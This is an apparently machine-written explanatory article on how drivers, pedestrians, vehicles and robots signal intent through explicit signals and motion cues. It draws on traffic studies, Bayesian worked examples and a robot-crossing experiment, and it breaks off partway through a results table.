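# Explicit signals and motion cues: when communicating intent helps agents coordinate and when it misleads

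## How signals and motion change what others expect

To cross safely in front of an approaching car, a pedestrian has to judge what the driver is about to do. They can't see the driver's intention, so they have to infer it from the car's speed, whether it is slowing, and perhaps a wave or a flash of the headlights. Ships meeting in a channel face the same problem, and so do a warehouse robot and the worker whose path it crosses, or two software agents working on the same files. One party can tell the other what it is going to do, or leave the other to infer this from its behaviour.

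An agent's *intent* is what it is going to do next, such as yield, turn or edit a given file. This definition assumes less than the everyday one, so a driverless car that is about to stop has the intent to yield whether or not machines have minds. An *explicit signal* is an act whose purpose is to tell others the agent's intent, such as a turn signal, a wave, a light or a message. An *implicit cue* is evidence of intent in the agent's conduct itself, such as slowing down or changing course.

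Drivers seem to communicate mostly through movement and context rather than explicit signals. Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, describe a German study in which motorway drivers kept a spoken diary of lane changes. Movement made up 42% of the communication they described, context such as the spacing between vehicles 45%, and explicit signals such as indicators only 13%, though what drivers mention may differ from what influences them. Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*, cite research that found a recurring factor in fatal intersection crashes was one driver's mistaken assumption that another would yield.

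### Where the line runs between a signal and a cue

Like the definitions above, the one that *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021) adopts from the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal and colleagues is based on purpose. Communication is explicit when the sender aims to share specific information, and implicit when the information is inherent in behaviour and nobody set out to send it. Other definitions also consider meaning. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (Che, Okamura and Sadigh, 2018), which describes a robot that announces its intent to a person whose path it crosses, requires an explicit signal to be deliberate and unambiguous, while an implicit one takes context and common ground to interpret.

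The two tests often agree, but not always. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of someone at a desk who tells a robot assistant, "It's dark in here." The remark is explicit by the purpose test, because the speaker means it as a request, but implicit by the ambiguity test, because the robot needs context to recognize the request. Eye contact is hard to classify even by the purpose test alone. The review *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces* lists it with hand gestures as something senders do intentionally, whereas Campos and Adorno (2024), in *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications*, find eye gaze among the standard examples of implicit communication. Campos and Adorno classify an act only by whether the receiver can interpret it directly or has to infer its meaning, regardless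 of what the sender intended.

Markkula, Madigan and colleagues distinguish implicit from explicit communication in a third way. A road user's behaviour is implicit communication if it informs others and also changes how that road user moves or what that road user can see. It is explicit if it informs others without doing either. Braking to show that one will yield and turning one's head to look at someone are therefore implicit, while waving or sounding a horn is explicit. This test is attractive because an observer can apply it to video without guessing at anyone's intentions.

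A driver may deliberately slow early, or brake harder than necessary, to show a pedestrian that it is safe to go. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, call this short-stopping, and their simulations suggest why drivers do it. A simulated driver that looked only half a second ahead never short-stopped. The behaviour appeared once the driver weighed outcomes further into the future and also allowed for the effect of its own braking on the pedestrian's choice. Harder braking made the pedestrian more likely to go, which spared both of them a standoff in which each waits for the other. The extra braking looks like a signal because it is meant to change what the pedestrian expects, but the pedestrian has to interpret it like any other motion. It is probably best to call it a cue that the driver has deliberately amplified, though the boundary between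 signals and cues is unclear here.

It is even harder to attribute purpose to software that learned its behaviour by trial and error. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* avoids this problem by defining an implicit signal without reference to intention, as the information that other agents get from an agent's physical position. Explicit communication then means a message sent over a dedicated channel.

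### Three links between a plan and a belief

However one classifies it, a signal or cue has to travel some way before it changes what anyone expects. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*, break the journey into three links. Their model has two drivers, each with a plan for their own car, a belief about where the other car will be, and a limit on how much risk they will tolerate. Communication is the only thing that connects one driver to the other. It runs from the plan to a signal, from the signal to the observer, and from the observation to a changed belief. (They count motion as a kind of signal, so the account covers cues too.)

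*From plan to signal.* The simplest way to communicate a plan is to carry it out where others can see. A driver may also add a signal, such as using an indicator or slowing down purely to let the other car go first. Communication fails when the driver has a plan but shows nothing, or when the signal does not match what the sender then does. Such a mismatch is called a *false signal*, and it can result from error, a technical fault or deceit. Silence may be the more common failure. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018) reports that, of the traffic conflicts that arose from miscommunication, 47% involved no communication at all, another 11% lacked some necessary communication, and 42% happened while the parties were communicating.

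A pedestrian may miss a vehicle's light signal because they are looking the other way or the light is too faint at that distance. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, cite earlier work showing that people can make out flashing headlights from further away than a slowly pulsing band of light around the windscreen. For radio messages between vehicles, *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) lists lost packets, stale messages and malicious messages as possible problems.

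*From observation to belief.* Here the observer sees the signal clearly but draws the wrong conclusion, or a different one from another observer. *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI* tested lights on an automated car. eHMI, short for external human-machine interface, is the research literature's name for an *external display*, meaning lights, symbols or text on an automated vehicle that address people outside it. When the car was slowing down, people declined to cross in 93 of 640 trials with a fast light animation, about twice as many as the 44 of 640 with a slow one.

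Siebinga and colleagues ran their model on a simple motorway merge, with no indicators or other explicit signals, only position and speed. Two cars started on a collision course at 10 and 9 metres per second. Both braked, then the faster one accelerated and went first. So motion alone can settle who goes first, at least when each driver observes the other without error, as the simulation assumed. The researchers have not yet compared the model with data from real pairs of drivers.

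They also found a flaw in how their simulated drivers form beliefs, and it is an instructive one. Each driver's belief about the other car's position *t* seconds ahead is a bell curve with variance σ₀². After the driver observes the other car's current speed, the variance becomes

σ₁² = σ²σ₀² / (σ² + σ₀²/t²),

where σ² is the scatter in speed that the driver expects. The observed speed itself appears nowhere in this formula. It shifts the centre of the curve, but the curve gets narrower whatever the speed was. A car that alternates between braking and accelerating therefore makes the simulated observer more and more certain, when a sensible observer would keep all options open. Siebinga and colleagues leave the repair as an open question.

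### Bayes' rule at the kerb

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a signal should move a belief, and it is easiest to use with odds. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an entry in an online mathematics reference, gives posterior odds as prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a signal or movement is under one intent than under another.

Suppose the person at the kerb at first has no idea whether the car will yield, so the odds are 1:1. The car then slows, and suppose slowing at this point is three times as common among cars that will yield as among cars that won't. Then a light comes on at the front. If 90% of yielding cars show it and 5% of the others do, its likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The table shows what the person should believe in this case and some variations. Odds of *x*:1 correspond to a probability of *x* / (*x*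 + 1).

| What the person sees | Calculation | Odds of yielding | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1:1 | 50% |
| Slowing only | 1 × 3 | 3:1 | 75% |
| Reliable light only | 1 × 18 | 18:1 | 95% |
| Slowing and reliable light | 1 × 3 × 18 | 54:1 | 98% |
| Slowing, and a light that 45% of non-yielding cars also show | 1 × 3 × 2 | 6:1 | 86% |
| Motion that favours not yielding by 20:1, and reliable light | 1 × 1/20 × 18 | 0.9:1 | 47% |

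The numbers are made up, but a modest ratio for slowing is reasonable, because cars slow for many reasons. In a virtual-reality experiment by Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, an approaching car braked either for the participant or for a red light further along the road. When the car had no external display, participants set off while it was between 6 and 39 metres away in 21% of the trials in which it was yielding to them and in 11% of those in which it was not. They could partly tell the two cases apart, and the car did brake harder when yielding, at 2.43 metres per second squared rather than 1.52. Hard braking well short of a crossing deserves a higher ratio than a gentle loss of speed.

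The light's value as evidence depends mostly on how often non-yielding cars show it. If all yielding cars showed it, instead of 90%, the ratio would rise only from 18 to 20. If 45% of non-yielding cars showed it, instead of 5%, the ratio would fall to 2. Although the person would see the same light and the same slowing car, their chance of being wrong to expect it to yield would rise from about one in 55 to one in seven.

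Multiplying 3 by 18 assumes that signal and motion are independent given the intent. This means that among cars that will not yield, the slowing ones must be no more likely to show the light than the rest. According to Arbital, several pieces of evidence often fail this test, and a light on a car could fail it badly. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the lights came on whenever the car began to brake, whether for the pedestrian or for the traffic signal. If all cars worked that way, the light would add no information for someone who had already seen the car slow. Its ratio among slowing cars would be 1, so the correct odds would be 3:1, or 75%, rather than the 98% that multiplying by 18 gives.

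The calculation also assumes that the person looks at both the light and the car's motion. In the last row of the table, the motion is 20 times more typical of a car that will not stop. Someone who looks only at the light will put the probability that the car is yielding at 95%, but someone who also considers the motion will put it at 47%. Acting on a signal without checking it against the sender's conduct is called *overreliance*. It does the most damage when the signal has usually been right, because people then have the least reason to check.

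### How sure is sure enough

A belief of 98% sounds like enough to act on. Whether it is depends on the stakes. Say that crossing now gains the person one unit, a few seconds saved, and that stepping out in front of a car that does not stop costs 99 units. With probability *p* that the car yields, crossing is worth it only if *p* × 1 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 99, which works out at *p* above 99%. In odds the threshold is simply cost to gain, 99:1. The slowing car with the reliable light reaches 54:1, so the person should stay on the kerb a little longer. Another cue with a ratio of about 2 would be enough, and a car that has almost come to a standstill ought to provide that easily. (A cost ratio of 99 is, if anything, low for being run over.)

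Many pedestrians behave roughly like this. When the car in the virtual-reality experiment was yielding and had no display, 35% of crossings began only once it had stopped or nearly stopped. A larger share began while it was still more than 39 metres away, presumably because the pedestrians judged they could get across whatever it did. The simulated pedestrian in Markkula and colleagues' 2023 model shows similar caution. It misjudges the car's arrival time by as much in one direction as in the other, but it hesitates because a car arriving sooner than expected is far worse than one arriving later.

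A signal can therefore be informative without changing what someone does. Raising a person's confidence from 75% to 98% changes their decision if they need 90%, but not if they need 99%. Thresholds also affected who went first in an example from the merging model. Two cars started level at the same speed, but one driver would tolerate a perceived collision risk of up to 0.4 and the other up to 0.6. The more cautious driver braked first, and the other went ahead. This result is fragile, though. Each driver also has a lower risk limit, below which they return to their preferred speed, and raising the cautious driver's lower limit from 0.2 to 0.3 reversed the order.

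### Why believe a signal at all

The likelihood ratio of a light or a message depends on who sends it and why. Game theorists call messages *cheap talk* when they cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified. If drivers gain from being believed whether or not they yield, those who won't yield will send "I'm yielding" as often as those who will, and the ratio falls to 1. Cheap talk can still inform when the two sides want nearly the same thing, as the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982. Suppose a driver on a single-lane bridge radios ahead how long she needs to clear it, with anything from 0 to 60 seconds equally likely. The driver at the far end wants to wait exactly that long, but she wants him to wait three seconds more. He cannot trust a precise figure, because she would pad it. In their model she can credibly send at most three rough messages: under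 8 seconds, 8 to 28, or over 28. If she needs exactly 8 seconds, she wants him to wait 11. The lowest message would make him wait 4 and the middle one 18, which are equally far from 11, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. There is always another equilibrium, in which he ignores the radio and it doesn't matter what she says.

A *costly signal* is credible because a sender gives up more to send it falsely than to send it truthfully. It separates honest from dishonest senders if the gain from being believed is greater than what an honest sender gives up and smaller than what a dishonest one does. A well-known example from biology is the gazelle that leaps high when it notices a predator, which a sick gazelle could not do. Braking is somewhat similar. A driver who is going to yield has to brake anyway, so braking early takes little extra, while a driver who means to go first loses speed and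 time by faking it. This is one reason to trust motion more than a lamp. However, a pedestrian still can't be sure whom the driver is braking for, because a driver who is stopping for a red light loses nothing extra by misleading the pedestrian.

Even an honest signal needs a *convention*, an understanding of its meaning that sender and receiver share. The philosopher David Lewis reduced the problem to a game in his book *Convention* (1969). The game has two states of the world, two signals and two acts. Only the sender sees the state, only the receiver acts, and both want the act to fit the state. For example, a driver will yield or not, the driver's lamp is on or off, and a pedestrian crosses or waits. "On means yielding" and "on means not yielding" both work perfectly, provided the driver and pedestrian follow the same one. If they follow different ones, the pedestrian makes the wrong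 choice every time, although nobody has lied. A lamp that is always on would do less harm, since the pedestrian would learn nothing from it but would still be right half the time if the driver were equally likely to yield or not. Che and colleagues accordingly count symbols, lights and sirens as explicit only if people have already established their meanings. Informal traffic signals often lack an established meaning. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* notes that no official set of them exists and that most are ambiguous, and the behaviours that Markkula and colleagues collected in 2020 include headlight flashes both from drivers who were giving way and from drivers who were about to go first.

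## Turn signals at road junctions

In Britain, the government guide *Signals to other road users* gives the left indicator three meanings: moving in to the left, turning left, or stopping on the left. A driver who indicates before a side road, planning to stop just past it, is signalling truthfully, but someone waiting in the side road will probably expect a turn. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* therefore tells drivers not to indicate until they are passing the side road.

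The Code seems to advise drivers to make whichever assumption about someone else's indicator is safer. They should remember that an indicator may still be on from an earlier manoeuvre, and go only when they are satisfied that it is safe. But they should not overtake someone who is indicating right, even if they believe that driver has forgotten to cancel the signal (*Using the road, 159 to 203*).

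### What motion adds to the indicator

In *The effect of motion and signalling on drivers' ability to predict intentions*, Lee and Sheppard (2016) compared how much drivers rely on a vehicle's indicator and on its movement. They filmed a car and a motorcycle approaching two junctions in Malaysia, from the viewpoint of an oncoming driver on the main road. Each vehicle either turned into the junction or went straight on, with its indicator on or off. The clips lasted two seconds and ended just before the wheels began to turn. Forty student drivers, with an average of three years' driving experience, watched the clips in one block and saw only the final frame of each as a photograph in another. After each of 224 trials, they judged whether the vehicle would turn.

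A signal was *valid* if the indicator was on before the vehicle turned or off before it went straight, and *invalid* otherwise. Half the trials were invalid, so the indicator didn't help predict whether the vehicle would turn, but participants got no feedback that would have shown them this.

Lee and Sheppard scored accuracy with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where *H* is the share of turning vehicles that a participant correctly expected to turn, *F* is the share of straight-going vehicles that the participant wrongly expected to turn, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing scores 0. For someone who leans towards neither answer, a score of 1 means about 69% correct, 2 means 84% and 3 means 93%. A negative score means being wrong more often than right.

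| What drivers saw | Valid signal | Invalid signal |
|---|---|---|
| Video, both vehicles | 3.03 | 1.56 |
| Photograph, both vehicles | 2.63 | 0.08 |
| Photograph, car only | 2.81 | −0.59 |
| Photograph, motorcycle only | 2.46 | 0.75 |

Motion added only 0.40 to the score when the signal was valid, but 1.48 when it was invalid. Participants scored 0.08 on photographs with invalid signals. If they had relied on the indicator alone, they would have got every invalid trial wrong and scored far below zero. The near-zero score suggests that other cues in the photographs, such as the vehicle's angle, influenced participants about as strongly as the misleading indicator did.

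A rough way to separate the effects of the indicator and the other cues is to assume that they add when they agree and subtract when they conflict. The other cues then contribute half the sum of the valid and invalid scores, and the indicator contributes half the difference. For photographs, this gives 1.36 for the other cues and 1.28 for the indicator. For video, it gives 2.30 and 0.74, so the other cues counted about three times as much as the indicator once drivers could see the vehicle move.

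Lee and Sheppard conclude that the photographs of cars with invalid signals actively misled drivers. That is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. The score of −0.59 differed from zero at *p* = 0.029, which misses the threshold of 0.00625 they had set to allow for eight comparisons. Motorcycles misled people less in photographs, perhaps because a motorcycle leans and its rider's head is visible, but in the videos drivers judged cars more accurately than motorcycles (2.59 against 2.00). The researchers suspect that a car's movement is easier to see because the car is bigger. The experiment can't show which movements helped, since it didn't vary slowing, position and head turns separately.

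### British and Malaysian drivers

*Cross-cultural effects on drivers' use of explicit and implicit communicative cues* (Sheppard, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment, run online with 83 British and 100 Malaysian student drivers. The researchers used no photographs this time. They reused the Malaysian clips and filmed matching ones at two junctions in Wrexham, Wales, so that neither group saw only unfamiliar roads. Each participant judged 96 clips, half of them with invalid signals.

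| Drivers | Car, valid | Car, invalid | Motorcycle, valid | Motorcycle, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | 2.78 | 0.83 | 2.65 | 0.41 |
| Malaysian | 2.84 | 1.69 | 2.08 | 1.89 |

Across both vehicles, invalid signals cut the British drivers' score from 2.71 to 0.62, but the Malaysian drivers' score only from 2.46 to 1.79. Sheppard and colleagues think that experience on their own roads had taught the British drivers to watch the indicator, which is efficient where most people use it, and the Malaysian drivers to read other cues, because many people there don't signal.

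The Malaysian results are perhaps the best support for this, because they compare the same people's responses to both vehicles. A motorcycle's indicator hardly affected their accuracy (2.08 against 1.89), while a car's affected it more. Sheppard and colleagues cite a study in which Malaysian motorcyclists signalled only about 40% of the times they should have. Another study, in Da Nang, Vietnam, found signalling rates of about 68% for cars and 40% for motorcycles.

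There are reasons for caution, though. Sheppard and colleagues cite no measured rate for Britain, so the link between habits and judgements is an inference. Groups from the same country can also differ. In the 2016 experiment invalid signals lowered the video score of Malaysian students by 1.47, roughly twice the 0.67 of 2023. (The two scales aren't quite the same. The correction for perfect scores limits d′ to about 3.7 in the first experiment and 2.9 in the second, because the second had fewer trials per condition.)

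The results also don't show that Malaysians are better at predicting turns in general. Because half the signals were invalid, the best strategy was to ignore the indicator, which would be a bad strategy on most roads. When the scores are roughly converted to percentages, the British drivers were about 2 points more accurate with valid signals and the Malaysians about 19 points more accurate with invalid ones. The British approach would therefore do better wherever fewer than about one vehicle in ten had an invalid signal.

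### How often drivers signal

In *Characteristics of turn signal use at intersections in baseline naturalistic driving*, Sullivan, Bao and colleagues (2015) found that American drivers did not signal 25% of left turns and 29% of right turns. Their data came from 108 people driving on ordinary streets during the baseline phase of a road trial of a safety system. Signalling was about five times more likely on major and minor roads than on local ones, and 1.5 times more likely when there was a vehicle ahead. Turn direction also mattered, but the driver's age and gender did not. The researchers suggest that traffic volume may explain the pattern, which would make sense if drivers signal more when there is someone to see it. They conclude that a turn signal alone may not be reliable enough to predict a driver's path.

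This study covered only turns, so it doesn't measure the other important rate, how often drivers signal and then go straight on.

It also matters when a driver signals. *Exploring turn signal usage patterns in lane changes* (Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,791 lane changes by 103 drivers on highways around Gothenburg in Sweden. Drivers signalled beforehand in 60% of them, only after starting to move across in 33%, and not at all in 7%. Counting every signal would give a rate of 93%, which includes the third of lane changes that began before the indicator came on.

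Earlier studies found very different rates of signalling during lane changes. Among those that Jokhio and colleagues review, one in Ohio found that drivers signalled 92% of the time with an observer in the car, while one in Virginia without an observer found 44%. In a set of American crashes and near-crashes, drivers had signalled 85% of planned lane changes to the left but only 24% of those they made suddenly to avoid hitting something ahead. An unlit indicator is therefore least reliable as a sign that a car will stay in its lane when its driver faces an emergency.

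### What an unlit indicator means

The absence of a signal is also informative, provided that drivers signal often enough for others to notice when they don't. Suppose, for example, that 30% of the vehicles approaching a junction turn, 73% of those signal, and 2% of the vehicles going straight on signal by mistake. The 73% is in line with the American study, but the other two figures are invented.

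Out of 1,000 vehicles, 300 turn, and 219 of these signal. Of the 700 that go straight, 14 signal. Turning vehicles therefore make up 219 of the 233 that signal (94%) and 81 of the 767 that don't (11%). An observer who initially puts the chance of a turn at 30% should raise it to 94% if the indicator is flashing and lower it to 11% if it is off.

The next table keeps the share of turning vehicles at 30% and changes only the signalling habits.

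| Turning vehicles that signal | Straight-going vehicles that signal | Chance of a turn, indicator on | Chance of a turn, indicator off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 2% | 94% | 11% |
| 95% | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| 40% | 2% | 90% | 21% |
| 73% | 10% | 76% | 11% |
| 40% | 10% | 63% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% |

If fewer turning drivers signal, this mostly weakens an unlit indicator as evidence that a vehicle won't turn. When only 40% of turning drivers signal, a lit indicator still means a turn in 90% of cases, but the chance that a vehicle with its indicator off will turn almost doubles. Drivers may also signal without turning because they forgot to cancel the indicator or plan to stop just past the junction. If more of them do so, a lit indicator is the signal that mostly becomes less reliable, and it could mean a turn 94% of the time in one town but only 63% in another. The last row has the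 signalling rates of the two experiments, where the indicator carried no information.

Signalling habits can differ between streets as well as between countries. Suppose that 85% of turning drivers signal on a main road, and that the odds of signalling are one-fifth as high on a local road, as the American study's estimate suggests. Then 53% of turning drivers signal on the local road. A driver whose indicator is off would have a 6% chance of turning on the main road and a 17% chance on the local one.

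These calculations may also explain why participants in both experiments said "turn" too often when signals were invalid. With the first row's figures, the other cues would have to favour going straight by about 16 to 1 to outweigh a lit indicator, but favour turning by only about 8 to 1 to outweigh an unlit one. A driver who brought such expectations to the experiment would say "turn" too often. The researchers offer a similar explanation, and another based on the consequences of each mistake. A driver who wrongly expects an oncoming car to turn across their path slows down unnecessarily, but one who wrongly expects it to go straight may hit it. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

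### The time it takes to read a signal

Even an accurate signal can slow the response of the person who sees it. In *Signals are informative but slow down responses when drivers meet bicyclists*, Walker (2005) used three laboratory experiments to study how drivers react to a cyclist at a T-junction. The cyclist gave an arm signal, an informal sign such as a glance, or no signal. According to Lee and Sheppard, participants saw photographs, had a particular driving manoeuvre to carry out, and pressed a button to brake if they judged the manoeuvre unsafe.

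Arm signals informed drivers fairly well and were easier to perceive than informal signs. However, in experiments they often slowed drivers' decisions, so fewer drivers stopped in time when the cyclist was at risk. Eye contact with the cyclist had the same effect. Walker conjectures that people can't help processing both as acts of communication, which takes extra time.

Lee and Sheppard's experiment would probably have missed such a delay, because participants answered after the clip had ended and had no time limit. On the road, the delay would matter most when time is short. A car at 40 km/h travels just over a metre in a tenth of a second. Walker found that drivers failed to react in time more often when they had less time to think, which is a good reason to signal early.

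### How software interprets an indicator

An automated car has to detect a turn signal before it can interpret it. *TLD* (2024), a dataset of 152,690 road images from several countries, labels turn signals separately from brake lights. The accompanying software tracks each vehicle, then classifies its lights over a sequence of images, because a single image might catch a flashing turn signal while it is off.

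The software then has to work out what the driver will do. *Accounting for Context in Plan Recognition, with Application to Traffic Monitoring* (Pynadath and Wellman, 2013; first published in 1995) does this with a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables linked by probabilities that lets a program infer the likely cause of what it observes. In this network, the driver's surroundings, desired exit and preferred speed affect the choice of manoeuvre, which in turn affects the car's movements and its turn signal. The probabilities allow for drivers who signal wrongly or not at all.

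In one of their examples, the surroundings change the network's estimate of what a driver intends, even without a signal. A car is in the middle lane of a three-lane highway where drivers normally overtake on the left. The car behind it moves into the right-hand lane. The network gives a 64% chance that this is a simple lane change and a 35% chance that the driver is overtaking. If another vehicle is blocking the way past on the left, the chance of overtaking rises to 53%. If there are also no other vehicles nearby, it rises to 61%. The car behind makes the same movement in all three cases, but its driver has more reason to overtake on the right in the second and third.

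The network also links a driver's successive signals, because drivers tend to be consistent. Someone who doesn't signal the first lane change of an overtaking manoeuvre is unlikely to signal the second. Suppose, for example, that three-quarters of drivers signal 95% of their turns and the rest only 7%, which again averages 73%. For an unfamiliar driver, an unlit indicator leaves an 11% chance of a turn, as before. That chance falls to 3% if the driver signalled their last turn and rises to 26% if they didn't.

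Sheppard and colleagues suggest that designers of automated cars might give indicators less weight in Malaysia than elsewhere. A network like this one would then need different signalling probabilities for different places, and preferably for different types of vehicle. Pynadath and Wellman presented their network as a demonstration, with perfect sensors and drivers who had only two goals, and left open how well it would scale up.

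### Plans sent by radio

A turn signal can show little more than a direction, while a radio message can carry a car's whole planned path. In *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) sort the messages that vehicles exchange into three classes. The first gives a vehicle's current state, such as its position and speed, or warns of a hazard. The second describes objects the vehicle has detected, and the third describes what it plans to do.

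*Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) simulated lane changes on a six-lane highway to estimate the possible benefit of this third class. A car planning to change lanes requested that a car in the next lane make room by braking gently for a second. Before sending the request, it had to predict whether the gap would be useful and safe. When this prediction assumed that nearby vehicles would keep their current speed, 57% of the coordinated lane changes succeeded in lighter traffic and 41% in denser traffic. When cars had access to other vehicles' plans, 85% succeeded in lighter traffic and 79% in denser traffic. The benefit was similar when a stationary vehicle blocked one lane.

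These results are close to a best case. In the simulation, the "shared" plans came from the same rules that moved the vehicles, so they were nearly perfect. They also covered every vehicle up to 500 metres ahead, while the simpler predictions covered only the nearest ones. Some of the improvement may come from looking further ahead. A better predictor than constant speed might narrow the gap, though assuming constant acceleration gave similar results.

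A vehicle broadcasts its plan in these messages when the plan changes significantly, and otherwise once a second. Silence of up to a second should therefore mean that the plan hasn't changed significantly, but a receiver can't immediately distinguish this from a lost message about a new plan. At 120 km/h, a car travels 33 metres in that second.

Silence never counts as agreement. A car requesting room repeats its request every tenth of a second and drops the request if it receives no acceptance within a second. In *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (2026), any message from the other car except an acceptance counts as a refusal.

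An agreement can also become stale because the traffic changes. *When Cooperation Should End* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the car that made the request cancels as soon as it no longer has a reason to change lanes. The other car stops making room, and the first car repeats the cancellation until it gets a reply. In simulations, this halved the average time cars spent in unsuccessful agreements. Without cancellation, an agreement could tie up both cars for up to eight seconds. The rule will sometimes cancel too early, since the reason for changing lanes may return a moment later.

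So far, sharing plans is optional. The American engineering body SAE made it an option in its 2023 standard for coordinating manoeuvres. In 2025, its European counterpart ETSI was still discussing plan sharing for its own manoeuvre messages, but had made a future trajectory an optional part of the routine messages that vehicles send about themselves. Hu and colleagues report that most evaluation of cooperative driving still takes place in simulations and offline tests.

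Forged messages are a harder problem than lost or stale ones. Hu and colleagues describe defences for shared reports of detected objects. One of them combines reports from random groups of vehicles and compares the results with what the car itself perceives. This works because the car can check whether the objects are there. It can't detect a false promise to make room until the sender should have started braking. The protocol in *When Cooperation Should End* offers some protection, because the requesting car changes lanes only once a large enough gap has opened. If the other car never brakes, the requesting car stays in its lane and loses a few seconds.

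## A mobile robot crossing a person's path

Someone walking across a room towards a moving robot has a few seconds to decide whether to pass in front of it or behind it. Che and colleagues built a robot that helps with this decision. It accounts for the person's likely reaction when planning its movement, and it can send vibrations to a device the person wears. One pattern means the robot will yield, and another means it will go first.

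The researchers chose vibration because it reaches one person immediately, even if that person is looking at or listening to something else. They studied paths that cross at right angles because people who meet head-on already have a strong habit of passing on the right, which would have made the effect of communication harder to see.

### How signal and motion combine

To plan its movements, the robot needs an estimate of what the person believes about it. Che and colleagues get this from Bayes' rule:

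P(intent | motion, signal) ∝ P(motion | intent) × P(signal | intent) × P(intent)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot calculates the right-hand side for yielding and for going first, then scales the two results so they add up to 1. Treating motion and signal as independent is an approximation, because the same planner chooses both.

The model assumes that people expect a robot to move sensibly given its intent. A robot that will yield should not move quickly towards the person, and one that will go first should keep to its normal speed. Movements count for less when the robot is far away.

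For the signal, the likelihood is proportional to A·e^(−t/M) + 1 under the intent that the signal announces, and to 1 under the other intent. Here *t* is the time since the signal, *A* sets its initial strength and *M* sets how slowly it fades. If the two intents were equally likely beforehand and the motion is uninformative, the person's belief in the announced intent is

(A·e^(−t/M) + 1) / (A·e^(−t/M) + 2).

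The table uses the illustrative values *A* = 18 and *M* = 4 seconds. The last column is for a robot whose motion favours the opposite intent by 4 to 1.

| Time since signal | Likelihood ratio of signal | Belief, motion uninformative | Belief, motion contradicts signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 19 | 95% | 83% |
| 4 s | 7.6 | 88% | 66% |
| 8 s | 3.4 | 77% | 46% |
| 12 s | 1.9 | 65% | 32% |

A signal's influence should fade over time, because the signal indicates only what the robot is about to do, and the robot may since have changed its plan. Che and colleagues took the shape of the curve for this decline from research on how people forget words over short periods. They checked that the model gave plausible results in a few example crossings, but they did not measure how quickly people stop relying on a real signal.

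In one of those examples, a recorded crossing, the robot had slowed down to let a person pass. The researchers asked what the model would predict if the robot had first falsely announced that it would not yield. The predicted belief that the robot would yield fell at first, as if the person believed the signal, and then rose as the robot slowed.

This test was run only in the model, and the recovery is partly built in because the formula makes every signal fade regardless of what the robot does. The formula also gives the next signal full strength, although a real person who had noticed a false signal would probably trust the next one less. The opposite error would be more dangerous, because someone who wrongly believes that the robot will yield may step in front of it before they can tell from its motion that it won't.

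### When a signal is worth sending

Every half second, the planner computes a new plan for the next three seconds. The robot can announce that it will yield, announce that it will go first, or send no signal. For each option, the planner finds the best movement and predicts how the person would respond. It then scores the plan on the robot's progress, the person's effort and the risk of collision, and subtracts a fixed penalty if the plan includes a signal. The robot carries out the first half second of the best plan before the next update.

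Each signal carries a fixed penalty because constant signals would distract or annoy people. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for a misunderstanding and 1 point for a signal. If the person has no idea who will go first, a signal with a likelihood ratio of 19 cuts their chance of being wrong from 50% to 5%. That saves 4.5 points on average, so the signal is worth sending. If the person is already 95% sure, the same signal cuts their chance of being wrong from 5% to about 0.3%, which saves less than half a point on average.

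In simulations, the robot signaled only when it started at intermediate distances from the crossing point, where it was unclear who should go first. When it started closer, the planner predicted that the person would let it pass, and when it started farther away, that the person would go ahead.

The planner also slowed the robot early when the robot was going to yield, though no rule required this. Early slowing made the simulated person more likely to go ahead, which improved the score. Drivers who brake early for pedestrians may be doing much the same thing.

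However, the score doesn't directly reward honesty. A robot that scores higher by going first signals that it will do so because it scores best if the person waits, and this keeps the signal accurate. With a different scoring rule, the same planner might score higher by sending a false signal.

The predictions about people were based on data from only four participants, who each walked 64 crossings with a robot that yielded and 64 with one that ignored them. The model also assumes that someone who is 80% sure the robot will yield acts on that belief 80% of the time. A cautious person might always wait until they were more than 80% sure. Che and colleagues note that a different formula could allow for this.

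### What twelve people did

Che and colleagues tested the system with 12 people, who crossed the robot's path in an 8 by 10 metre room. The robot could use both the vibration signal and planned motion in one condition, and only planned motion in another. In the baseline condition, it avoided collisions without predicting what the person would do.

The researchers taught everyone the signals beforehand. One long vibration meant the robot would go first, and three short pulses meant it would yield. All 12 people then identified every signal correctly in a test. Each condition had 20 crossings. The first ten were practice, and after each one the researchers revealed what the robot had intended. Participants also answered arithmetic questions so that they wouldn't concentrate only on the robot.

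Someone who understands the robot should pass in front when it is going to yield and behind when it isn't.

| Average result | Signal and planned motion | Planned motion only | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed in front, robot meant to yield | 94% | 72% | 33% |
| Passed in front, robot meant to go first | 11% | 50% | 55% |
| Path length, robot meant to yield | 6.42 m | 6.62 m | 6.79 m |
| Path length, robot meant to go first | 6.64 m | 6.68 m | 6.91 m |
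| Trust in the robot, from 1 to 7 | 6.58 | 4.58 | 3.33 |

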